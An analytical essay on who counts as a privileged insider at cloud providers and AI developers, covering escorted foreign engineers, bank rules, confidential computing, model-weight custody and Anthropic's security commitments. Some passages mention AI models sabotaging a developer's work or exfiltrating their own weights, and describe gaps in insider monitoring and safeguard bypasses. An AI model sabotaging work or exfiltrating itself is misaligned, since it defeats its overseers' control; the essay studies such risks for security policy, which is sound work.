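One of Microsoft's contractors, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, according to an employee who spoke to ProPublica anonymously. They handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China each month. At least one other firm employed escorts, so the total was probably higher. An Insight Global advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour. It required a Secret clearance but described technical skills only as "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

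Escorting was in effect a two-person rule, but the cleared escort often couldn't recognise misuse. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious. Federal guidance on maintenance by uncleared or foreign workers already called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared.

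Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, which is true if access means having an account. But an engineer has much of the power of an account if an escort will run her commands without understanding them, and a list of account holders would name only the escort. The counting procedure for indirect access would also miss the engineer if it included only people who can act alone, because she needs the escort's help. When the escort can't judge the commands, it makes more sense to count the engineer as if she ran them herself.

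People who helped to build the system defended it. Erickson said that engineers could disrupt only systems of limited scope, and that escorting provided a recording and a witness. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, pointed to training and audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica found no confirmed attack through the escorts, but could not tell whether one had occurred. Logs help with investigations afterwards, but by then a command that copies a password file has already done harm.

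Indy Crowley, who had presented Microsoft's case to federal officials, recalled that one official, when asked, couldn't say whether only US citizens had written the code in products from other suppliers, such as IBM. Crowley had a point, since a developer abroad might reach government data through a software update without speaking to an escort. But customers can test an update before installing it, and have much less chance to examine a command that someone pastes into a live system. His argument is therefore a better reason to count release staff as insiders than to ignore support engineers.

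Defence officials had suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud directly, but Crowley said this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive. Escorts were cheaper, partly because Microsoft required them to have security clearances but not to be engineers.

### Washington's response

Within days of the story, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon clouds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access defence systems, ProPublica reported. But in August his department told ProPublica that using escorted foreign engineers "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country.

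Later that month Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and ordered an outside audit of the escort programme, including the code that Chinese nationals had submitted, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. He also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security.

Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about escorting. But it did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China in its 2025 security plan, which ProPublica obtained. FedRAMP now requires providers to state nationality rules for every type of account, but this might not have revealed the engineers, because they didn't need accounts.

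In September 2025 the Pentagon revised its guide to allow only staff from "non-adversarial countries". ProPublica reported that escorts had to be technically qualified in the systems they were giving access to, and that providers had to log the commands and the identities of both the escort and the person escorted. This was a sensible fix because it addressed both the escorts' lack of skill and the engineers' location. By June 2026, according to InfusionPoints, the guide allowed escorting only for physical access by people such as cleaners and delivery workers. Anyone who runs commands or provides technical support has to meet the personnel requirements themselves.

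Congress also passed a defence law, which President Trump signed in December 2025, requiring the department to deny people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea direct or indirect access to its cloud systems, according to ProPublica. The ban on indirect access closes the gap that had allowed escorting.

Accounts of the law differ on whom it bars. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain countries. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even when an American supervises them. A Chinese citizen with a green card who works in Seattle would be barred only under the citizenship ban, and an American working in Shanghai only under the location ban.

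Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, told ProPublica that Chinese citizens and companies would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. That pressure is strongest on people inside China, which is a reason to prefer the location test. However, the services could also put pressure on someone abroad by threatening their relatives. A citizenship test would cover more of the people exposed to such threats, but also many who are under no pressure.

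An earlier House proposal, Stefanik's (2025) *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*, would have counted even more people because it included receiving technical information about a system, such as its configuration, security controls or access logs. An engineer who only read an error report would have counted. The proposal takes account of what people know, as the IAEA does for nuclear sites, but support staff now share such reports constantly, and a provider could struggle to list everyone who had seen one.

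The law covers only the Defense Department, but ProPublica reported that Microsoft had also used staff in China on cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The law required the defence secretary to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and annually for the next three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked in December 2025 how the investigation and audit were going.

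### What the EU requires for banks

European banks use the same large cloud providers as the Pentagon, but the EU regulates the providers' staff much less directly. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains responsible for its computer risks when it hires a provider. The contract must specify where the provider will store and process data and how it will protect that data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect and audit the provider.

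A single bank has little chance of properly examining a company the size of Amazon, and separate audits by dozens of banks would waste a lot of time. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities therefore oversee the most important providers themselves. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A provider that doesn't cooperate with information requests or inspections can face daily penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

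The law regulates the cloud provider, so a host engineer in Dublin doesn't become an insider of every bank whose data she could reach. Designating her employer as critical doesn't classify her post or require the authorities to vet her. An inspector could criticise the provider for giving too many engineers access to its hosts, but the law doesn't list which engineers those are.

The Commission's detailed rules come closer to covering cloud staff, because they require suppliers' staff who use a bank's systems to have individual identities. They plainly cover a support engineer who logs in to the bank's database, but much less clearly cover a host engineer who can read the machine's memory without logging in to any of the bank's systems, even though she may be able to see more. A bank could fill this gap by asking, in its contract, which groups of staff can reach its decrypted data and how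 the provider screens them.

### Designing staff out

Providers often prefer to say that their staff can't reach customers' data than to promise that the staff are trustworthy. If staff had no access, the customer could leave them off its list of privileged insiders. Providers offer four main designs for preventing access, and each removes different people from that list.

The first is for the customer to hold the encryption keys. If the shipbuilder encrypts its drawings before uploading them and never gives the provider the key, the provider's storage staff and key-service administrators can't read them. DISA's guide adds that a customer who finds data in the wrong place can make it unreadable by deleting the key, without telling the provider. But the guide warns that readable data may remain in the memory of a running virtual machine, so if the shipbuilder opens the drawings on a rented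 machine, host engineers and release staff are again among those who could read them.

Some products called "customer-held keys" protect less than this. The shipbuilder may keep the master key on its own premises but let the provider's storage service request decryption as needed. The shipbuilder can cut off the provider's access, which is useful in a dispute or after a breach, but until it does, a corrupt release engineer could make the service copy whatever it decrypts.

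A second design, used in Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, requires support engineers to get the customer's approval before they see its data. The same people still have indirect access, but they can't act alone during routine support. Microsoft excludes some cases, including emergencies outside its standard procedures and engineers who come across customer data by accident while fixing the platform. The customer's approver also has to understand the request. An approver who doesn't can supervise the engineer little better than the escorts paid $18 an hour could.

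Amazon says that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to the hosts of its Nitro system or read the memory of the virtual machines on them. Operators can use only a fixed set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. Amazon hired the security company NCC Group to review the design, and in 2023 NCC Group reported finding no gap that would undermine those claims. Under this design, a host engineer who could once have read the memory of a customer's virtual machine would first have to change the system's software, which needs other people's approval and should leave a trail. This reduces the number of privileged insiders, but it makes the people who write, sign and release that software more important.

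Confidential computing does the most to reduce how many of the provider's employees a customer has to trust. The processor keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted while it is in use, with a key that the host software can't read. Before sending the drawings, the shipbuilder can request a signed statement from the processor of what software it has loaded. If the statement matches the software the shipbuilder expects, it doesn't have to trust the host engineers or most of the release staff. But the shipbuilder has to know which software to expect and why that version is safe. If it takes the provider's word for that, the release staff could still ship software that exposes the drawings.

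Data-centre technicians also still matter because they have physical access to the machines. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD trusted execution environments. Someone has to install the equipment inside the machine, which an engineer working remotely can't do, but data-centre technicians routinely open machines. Both chipmakers treat such physical attacks as outside what their designs protect against.

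With the strongest version of all four designs, the remaining insiders at the provider would be technicians with time alone at the machine and any release staff whose software the customer has agreed to trust. People at the chipmaker who could sign false statements would also count, though they work for neither the customer nor the provider. These are far fewer people than the first table lists, but each is hard for a customer to identify, and the designs do not stop sabotage by people who can't read the data.

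A customer also has to take much of this on trust. The US government, which has more leverage than almost any other customer, spent years asking Microsoft to explain how its GCC High product protected data moving between servers. By late 2024 reviewers still lacked confidence in the product's security, but FedRAMP authorised it anyway, according to ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*. The outside firms that assess products for FedRAMP work for the companies whose products they assess. A provider that wants its staff left off the list should have to show evidence of the design, and until it does, the customer would be safer counting them as insiders.

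### The former Amazon engineer

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle, copied data on about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians who held or had applied for credit cards from the bank Capital One. The bank stored the data with Amazon's cloud business, where Thompson had worked until 2016, so many people took the breach for an insider attack by the provider's staff.

Thompson searched for cloud customers who had configured their systems badly, and found that she could make a firewall Capital One ran on the cloud return its temporary credentials. She used them to list and copy the bank's stored data. Capital One had encrypted the data, but the credentials also let her decrypt it. She did not need a leftover Amazon account or access to Amazon's hosts. A jury convicted her of wire fraud and computer crimes in 2022.

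Whether she was an insider depends on both the definition and the organisation. CERT's definition covers former staff, so it plausibly makes her an insider of Amazon, but her old job did not give her authorised access to Capital One's data. CISA's definition might also count her because of what she had learned at Amazon, which may have helped her. But the technique was well known among security researchers, most of whom had never worked there. If Capital One had counted everyone with similar knowledge, its list of insiders would have included much of the profession.

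Checks on Amazon's current staff would not have covered Thompson, who had left about three years earlier. Designs for keeping operators out would not have helped either, because she came in through the customer's firewall. The firewall had permission to list and read far more storage than it needed to filter web traffic. On Capital One's own list, the entries that mattered were the firewall's account and the people who could change its permissions or had failed to restrict them.

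## Model weights: who is treated as having custody

An AI developer that rents its computers keeps its model weights on machines that belong to someone else, often thousands of them. Nuclear-style accounting works badly for weights because a stocktake would show nothing missing after a thief copied them. To have custody of its weights, a developer has to know where every copy is and who could make another.

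### From the training cluster to the backup

Suppose a developer trains a large model in a cloud provider's data centre. During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and every few hours the training program saves a complete copy, called a checkpoint. Staff test some checkpoints and choose one to release. They load it onto the machines that answer customers' questions, a step called serving, and back up the copies they want to keep. The table shows one plausible arrangement.

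| Stage | Who can read or copy the weights | Who can change them | Who approves a transfer | Host's staff with a possible way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Engineers who run the training job | The same engineers, and anyone who can alter the training code | Head of training | Host engineers, technicians, release staff |
| Storage | Storage administrators, and anyone they give permission | Anyone who can write to the storage | Owner of the storage account | Key-service administrators, if they can also get the encrypted copy |
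| Evaluation | Researchers who study the model's internals | Researchers who train a test copy further | Head of evaluation | The same as for training |
| Serving | Engineers who maintain the serving software | Release engineers, who choose which copy goes live | Release manager | The same as for training, at every data centre used |
| Backup | Backup operators, if they have the key | Anyone who can overwrite a backup | Whoever can order a restore | The same as for storage |

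Most employees who use the model only send it text and get text back, which leaves the weights where they are. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, notes that most uses don't need flexible access to read the full set. A developer can therefore let nearly all its staff use the model while giving very few of them access to the weights.

Serving the model creates the most copies of its weights. If the model needs 16 chips and the developer runs it on 48,000, 3,000 complete copies are in use. Software loads them automatically, so few of the developer's staff need to handle them, but each new data centre adds its own technicians to the list.

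A model's name does not always show which weights a host holds. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, but it has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report. Fable 5 has filters that block more kinds of request. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without those filters.

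### RAND's five levels

RAND concentrated on weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights. A method generally made the list if there was evidence that someone had used it in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND set a security level for each class:

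- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop most professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed hacking organisations.
- Level 5 should stop most of the operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority.

Level 3 explicitly mentions insiders, but vetting them is harder at the higher levels. At Level 3, a company is mostly looking for people who might steal out of greed or resentment. At Levels 4 and 5, it also has to consider that a foreign intelligence service might threaten a loyal engineer's family, which a credit check is unlikely to reveal.

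RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them, and running an insider-threat programme. At Level 3, it also calls for interfaces that let people use the weights but not copy them. This is probably the most useful of these measures, because it shortens the list of people authorised to access the copies without stopping anyone's work.

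By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's Llama appeared online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. The other model came from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases, a list of the developer's own staff would probably not have included the person responsible.

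### What Anthropic says it has reached

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put into effect ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a two-person rule for access to model weights. The controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic's accompanying report also mentions limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If a set of weights takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 100 megabits a second, copying it out takes about 44 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit offers much less protection against a technician who walks out with a disk.

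The two-person rule grew out of non-binding plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 and still keeps on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The plans were to end standing high-level access to weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware security device and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. Under a scheme like this, almost nobody might have access at a given moment, so the relevant list is of people who could get it within a day.

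### "Sophisticated" insiders

Anthropic's policy made surprising use of that longer list. The ASL-3 security standard is supposed to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. It originally explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing that ASL-3 was in effect, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

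A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. The company promised robust controls against basic insiders only.

Whether an insider is "sophisticated" here depends on access, not skill. A new engineer who could request access for an afternoon would be sophisticated, while a trained spy in the sales department would be basic. An employee who approved other people's requests but could not make one or reach the systems herself would also be basic, although nuclear rules put people in the equivalent job in the inner group.

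Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 30 have persistent access and another 270 can request it. Under this footnote, Anthropic's standard would cover theft by the other 700 but not by the 300 best placed to steal the weights. Nuclear plants and defence agencies single out the people with the most access for closer checks, whereas Anthropic did not require its standard to stop them.

Critics objected that the company had lowered a requirement just before declaring that it complied. They also pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many people the change affected, because the policy didn't define "systems that process model weights". The group might be small if the phrase meant only the training cluster and the main storage, but it could include most of the research staff if the phrase covered every machine on which researchers run experiments with the model.

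Anthropic described the change as a minor revision and gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3. The first danger was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger depended on many people having access to a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a way around the safeguards than because someone stole the model. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so they didn't change the risk much. The second danger was a model that could do the work of a junior researcher. There, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model might sabotage the company's work, which it could do without being stolen.

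The second reason is fairly convincing, but the first is weaker. A single thief can publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model, as happened with Llama. Theft is less likely because few employees could steal the weights, but it would be just as serious. Anthropic might still be right that tricks are more likely than theft, but that would be a reason to work on tricks first, not to leave out employees with access.

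Anthropic still restricted these people after excluding them from the standard, because the two-person rule applies to exactly the people who can get access. But it gave up the commitment that its controls would be strong enough to stop them.

### Are the cloud hosts' staff insiders?

Anthropic's weights also sit on machines that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which build competing models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put the company in breach of its own policy. The ASL-3 standard covers theft by "corporate espionage teams", and Habryka found no exemption for such teams at the three hosts. People at those companies can get to the machines, and he argued that Anthropic hadn't met the standard if it couldn't stop them from taking the weights.

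These people may count as sophisticated insiders, because they have persistent access to systems that process the weights. If so, the May change excluded them. Habryka thought this reading was a big stretch. Everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

Another defence of the company is that a technician who can touch the machine but has no authorised access to the weights is an outsider. On this view, the standard covers her and Anthropic's protections are strong enough to stop her. But the footnote doesn't mention authorisation. Its test is access to the systems, which a data-centre technician plainly has.

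The disagreement arises because the footnote seems to combine two tests. The word "insider" suggests a test based on a person's contract, which leaves out the hosts' staff. The line between basic and sophisticated insiders is based on access, and many of those staff would have enough to count as sophisticated. The same technician can therefore be classed as an outsider, whom Anthropic had promised to stop, or as a sophisticated insider, whom it had not promised to stop.

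Habryka's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, which would make little sense if the partner's whole staff were out of scope. This doesn't prove a breach, because technical measures, such as designs that keep cloud operators out of customers' data, may have prevented the hosts' staff from taking the weights.

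### The wording since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the footnote and stopped listing required controls for future models, an approach the company had found too rigid. Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks and the attackers that argument should address.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", so it accepts that an AI agent can be an insider.

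Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends industry-wide measures that go much further than the 2025 standard. Once AI can replace a company's researchers or double the pace of progress, even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The restrictions should apply to employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", and security should be roughly at RAND's Level 4. These recommendations cover the people Anthropic excluded in 2025, but it says it can't commit to following them alone.

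The recommendations also don't settle whether cloud hosts' staff count as insiders. A technician at Amazon is neither Anthropic's employee nor, in the usual sense, its contractor, though "other insiders" might include her. The policy also suggests that developers who are all subject to a credible safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. If Google were under such a regime, Anthropic could presumably leave Google's data-centre staff off the list. That would be a mistake, because a regime that restrains Google as a company wouldn't stop one of its technicians from stealing the weights for herself.

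Other developers' policies mention insiders more briefly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's framework as calling for safeguards that are robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)". This wording avoids the problem with Anthropic's footnote because it makes no exception for people with more access, but it gives no guidance on who counts as internal. The passage the paper cites from Google DeepMind's framework concerns models that might undermine human control inside the company, so the potential threat it addresses is the model rather than the staff who hold the weights.

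### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific rules on custody. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" can sign it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its security appendix calls for a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, much like a nuclear site's record of its containers. It also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to read or change those weights or the systems that control access to them.

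The last part covers indirect access, so it should include an accounts administrator who could add herself to the list. The code refers to employees and contractors, so it is less clear whether it covers a cloud host's staff. It also covers AI models as insider threats, because signatories must protect against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".

Delaney and colleagues point out that the code binds only the companies that sign it. Other companies must still show by other means that they comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

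California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their models. They must also report on the risks of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

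New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it asks about insiders | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Background checks on people who have or might obtain access to unreleased weights | Voluntary, but the Act behind it is enforceable |
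| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published description of how they protect weights from insiders | In force |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Substantially the same as SB 53 | Due in January 2027 |

Neither state sets a minimum standard for the framework. California can penalise a company for breaking its own rules on who may access the weights, but not for having weak rules. A developer could therefore exclude its most privileged staff from its security standard, much as Anthropic did in May 2025, though SB 53 would require it to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. That is useful to critics, but the EU's approach is better for deciding whom to vet, because it identifies people by what they can access and doesn't leave the choice to the company.

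### Evaluators at the next desk

None of these rules was written mainly for outside evaluators, but some evaluators now have more access than most employees. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

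A contract test limited to Anthropic's own staff would exclude all six. An access test would include them, probably as privileged insiders, since people who assess a company's risks learn where its defences are weak. The weights are not on Reuters' list of things they can't have, but a risk assessor can do much of the work by running a model and reading its records, and needs to be able to copy the weights only to run the model elsewhere.

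Anthropic shares a lot with the evaluators but withholds the architecture. According to the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The restriction makes sense because an engineer can memorise a design but not terabytes of numbers, and RAND's study found architecture much harder to protect than weights.

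Anthropic also keeps the six apart from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. This applies the need-to-know principle within the evaluator's organisation, so the list of insiders should name the six people rather than METR as a whole.

Four months earlier, in June, METR had much less access when it evaluated a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the model over the internet through OpenAI's interface (METR 2026). The staff could run a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's raw reasoning, but this kind of access doesn't let anyone copy the weights. The evaluators were therefore outsiders for theft but closer to insiders for misuse, because they could ask the model for things it would refuse to tell the public.

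In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, so it matters whether an assessor can download one or only run it on OpenAI's machines. Goodfire's researchers will study the models' internals during training, so they are the most likely to need something close to the weights themselves.

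Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the agreements fall short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

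These limits do little for the security of the weights. An assessor who reads staff messages might learn things that would help a thief, but she can't copy a model from them. OpenAI could let assessors talk to whomever they liked and still keep them away from the weights. The limits look better suited to protecting trade secrets and the company's reputation. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but quotes a condition that suggests the same purpose. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

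The companies also choose their own evaluators, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission certifies the inspectors whom a US nuclear plant must admit. When Anthropic picks outside reviewers for its risk reports, its policy bars anyone who has a financial interest in the company or whose family member, partner or housemate works there. These rules are good for finding candid reviewers, but they don't show whether a reviewer is in debt or under pressure from a foreign government, so evaluators who can reach the weights need the same vetting as employees who can. It would be safer if someone other than the company did the vetting, since a developer could otherwise use a failed check to get rid of a critic.

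### What regulators should hear about insiders

Delaney and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. On insiders, the report would cover three things:

- means, such as how much more harm a person could do with the internal model than with public ones
- motive, including how the company vets people, its records of security violations and statistics from its insider-risk programme
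- opportunity, including the number of people at each level of access, how the company monitors them and how it guards against manipulation of its staff

The details would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the defences publicly could help a malicious employee. This seems right, though a company could publish the headcounts with little risk.

The number of people at each level of access is the most useful item, but it will mislead if companies define the levels differently. One developer might report that 40 people can reach its weights, counting only those with permission today. Another might report 400 because it also counts everyone who can request permission and the technicians at its hosts. The second company would look ten times worse, even though it might have fewer people who could steal the weights. Regulators should therefore define each level before asking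 for the numbers.

Delaney and colleagues define insider threats as coming from "employees or contractors with privileged access". This definition would miss a host's technician unless the company treated her as a contractor. Its advantage over definitions based only on custody is that it covers people who misuse a model without taking the weights.

In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used the models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. A register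 of everyone who could copy the weights would not have included these contractors, even though they could use a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public.

Reports should also state how much of the monitoring is in place. According to the security commentary on Anthropic's August report, offline monitoring, which checks use of the models after the event, still didn't cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters. If a company tells a regulator only that it monitors its staff, the regulator can't tell whether the unmonitored staff are receptionists or the engineers who run the training job.

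## Whether clearance, nuclear and bank rules fit AI developers

No nuclear, clearance or bank rule applies to a company merely because it holds a valuable or dangerous AI model. These rules apply to an AI developer only if it does something else that they cover.

Clearance rules apply to an AI developer when it does classified work. Suppose a developer with 3,000 employees assigns 60 of them to a classified Pentagon project. Those 60 need clearances, and so do the senior manager, the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme. The other employees normally don't, even if some of them can copy the weights of the model the Pentagon is using.

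Nuclear access rules apply to licensed sites and certain materials, so they don't cover an AI developer that buys electricity from a neighbouring reactor. If one of the developer's engineers maintained software that could change the plant's systems, the plant would have to vet her, but only because of what she could do to the plant.

Bank rules apply to AI developers mainly through their contracts with banks. A European bank that relies on a developer's model for a critical function must have the right to audit the developer, and a bank licensed in New York must limit privileged accounts on its own systems. These rules protect the bank's data and services, so the bank has good reason to ask who can read its customers' conversations with the model, but much less reason to ask who can copy the weights.

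### The letter of 12 June

In June 2026 the US government restricted a developer's staff without using any of these rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it would need a licence before giving either of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction.

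The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the same day. The company couldn't screen its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer.

Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the warning came from an Amazon researcher, and Amazon's chief executive passed it on.

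If that was the concern, it had little to do with Anthropic's staff, who were involved because of the legal tool Lutnick chose. As with weapons data, US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Reddie doubts that this concept clearly covers using a model whose weights never leave the United States.

The order could have affected a very large number of people. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model, and warns that it might also cover indirect use. For example, it might have covered a foreign accountant whose company's expenses software sent her questions to Fable 5, even though she was no more able to copy the weights than any other customer.

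AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to withdraw the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. His letter did not permit the release of Fable 5, according to Gold's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026). Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but more filters. Read literally, the rules therefore let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5 but not the safer Fable 5.

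This lasted four days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

### An offer to help with vetting

President Trump had approved a gentler approach a week before the letter. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. This help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and securing data centres.

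Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. It doesn't specify which employees the government would help to vet, or what should happen to someone who fails. A company could have its whole staff checked, or only the people who can copy its weights.

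### Nationality as a separate test

The June letter used a nationality test, which classifies people by their citizenship or immigration status. Unlike a role, access or contract test, it can give different results for two engineers with the same job, permissions and employer.

Whether the order covers green-card holders depends on the exact wording. Lutnick wrote "foreign person", which in US export rules normally excludes them. Anthropic described the order as covering any "foreign national", which would ordinarily include them.

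Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are not US citizens, and 120 of those 300 have green cards. Forty of the 1,000 can copy the weights. If nationality has no connection with access, the counts are:

| Test | People counted | Of these, able to copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | 40 | 40 |
| Foreign persons, without green-card holders | 180 | About 7 |
| Everyone who isn't a citizen | 300 | 12 |

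Barring the 180 foreign persons would exclude seven of the people who can copy the weights and leave 33. This would halve the risk of theft only if each of the seven were nearly five times as likely to steal the weights as each of the other 33 (33 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.7). That might be true if a particular foreign intelligence service could threaten their relatives at home. It seems much less likely if the seven come from, say, Canada, India and France.

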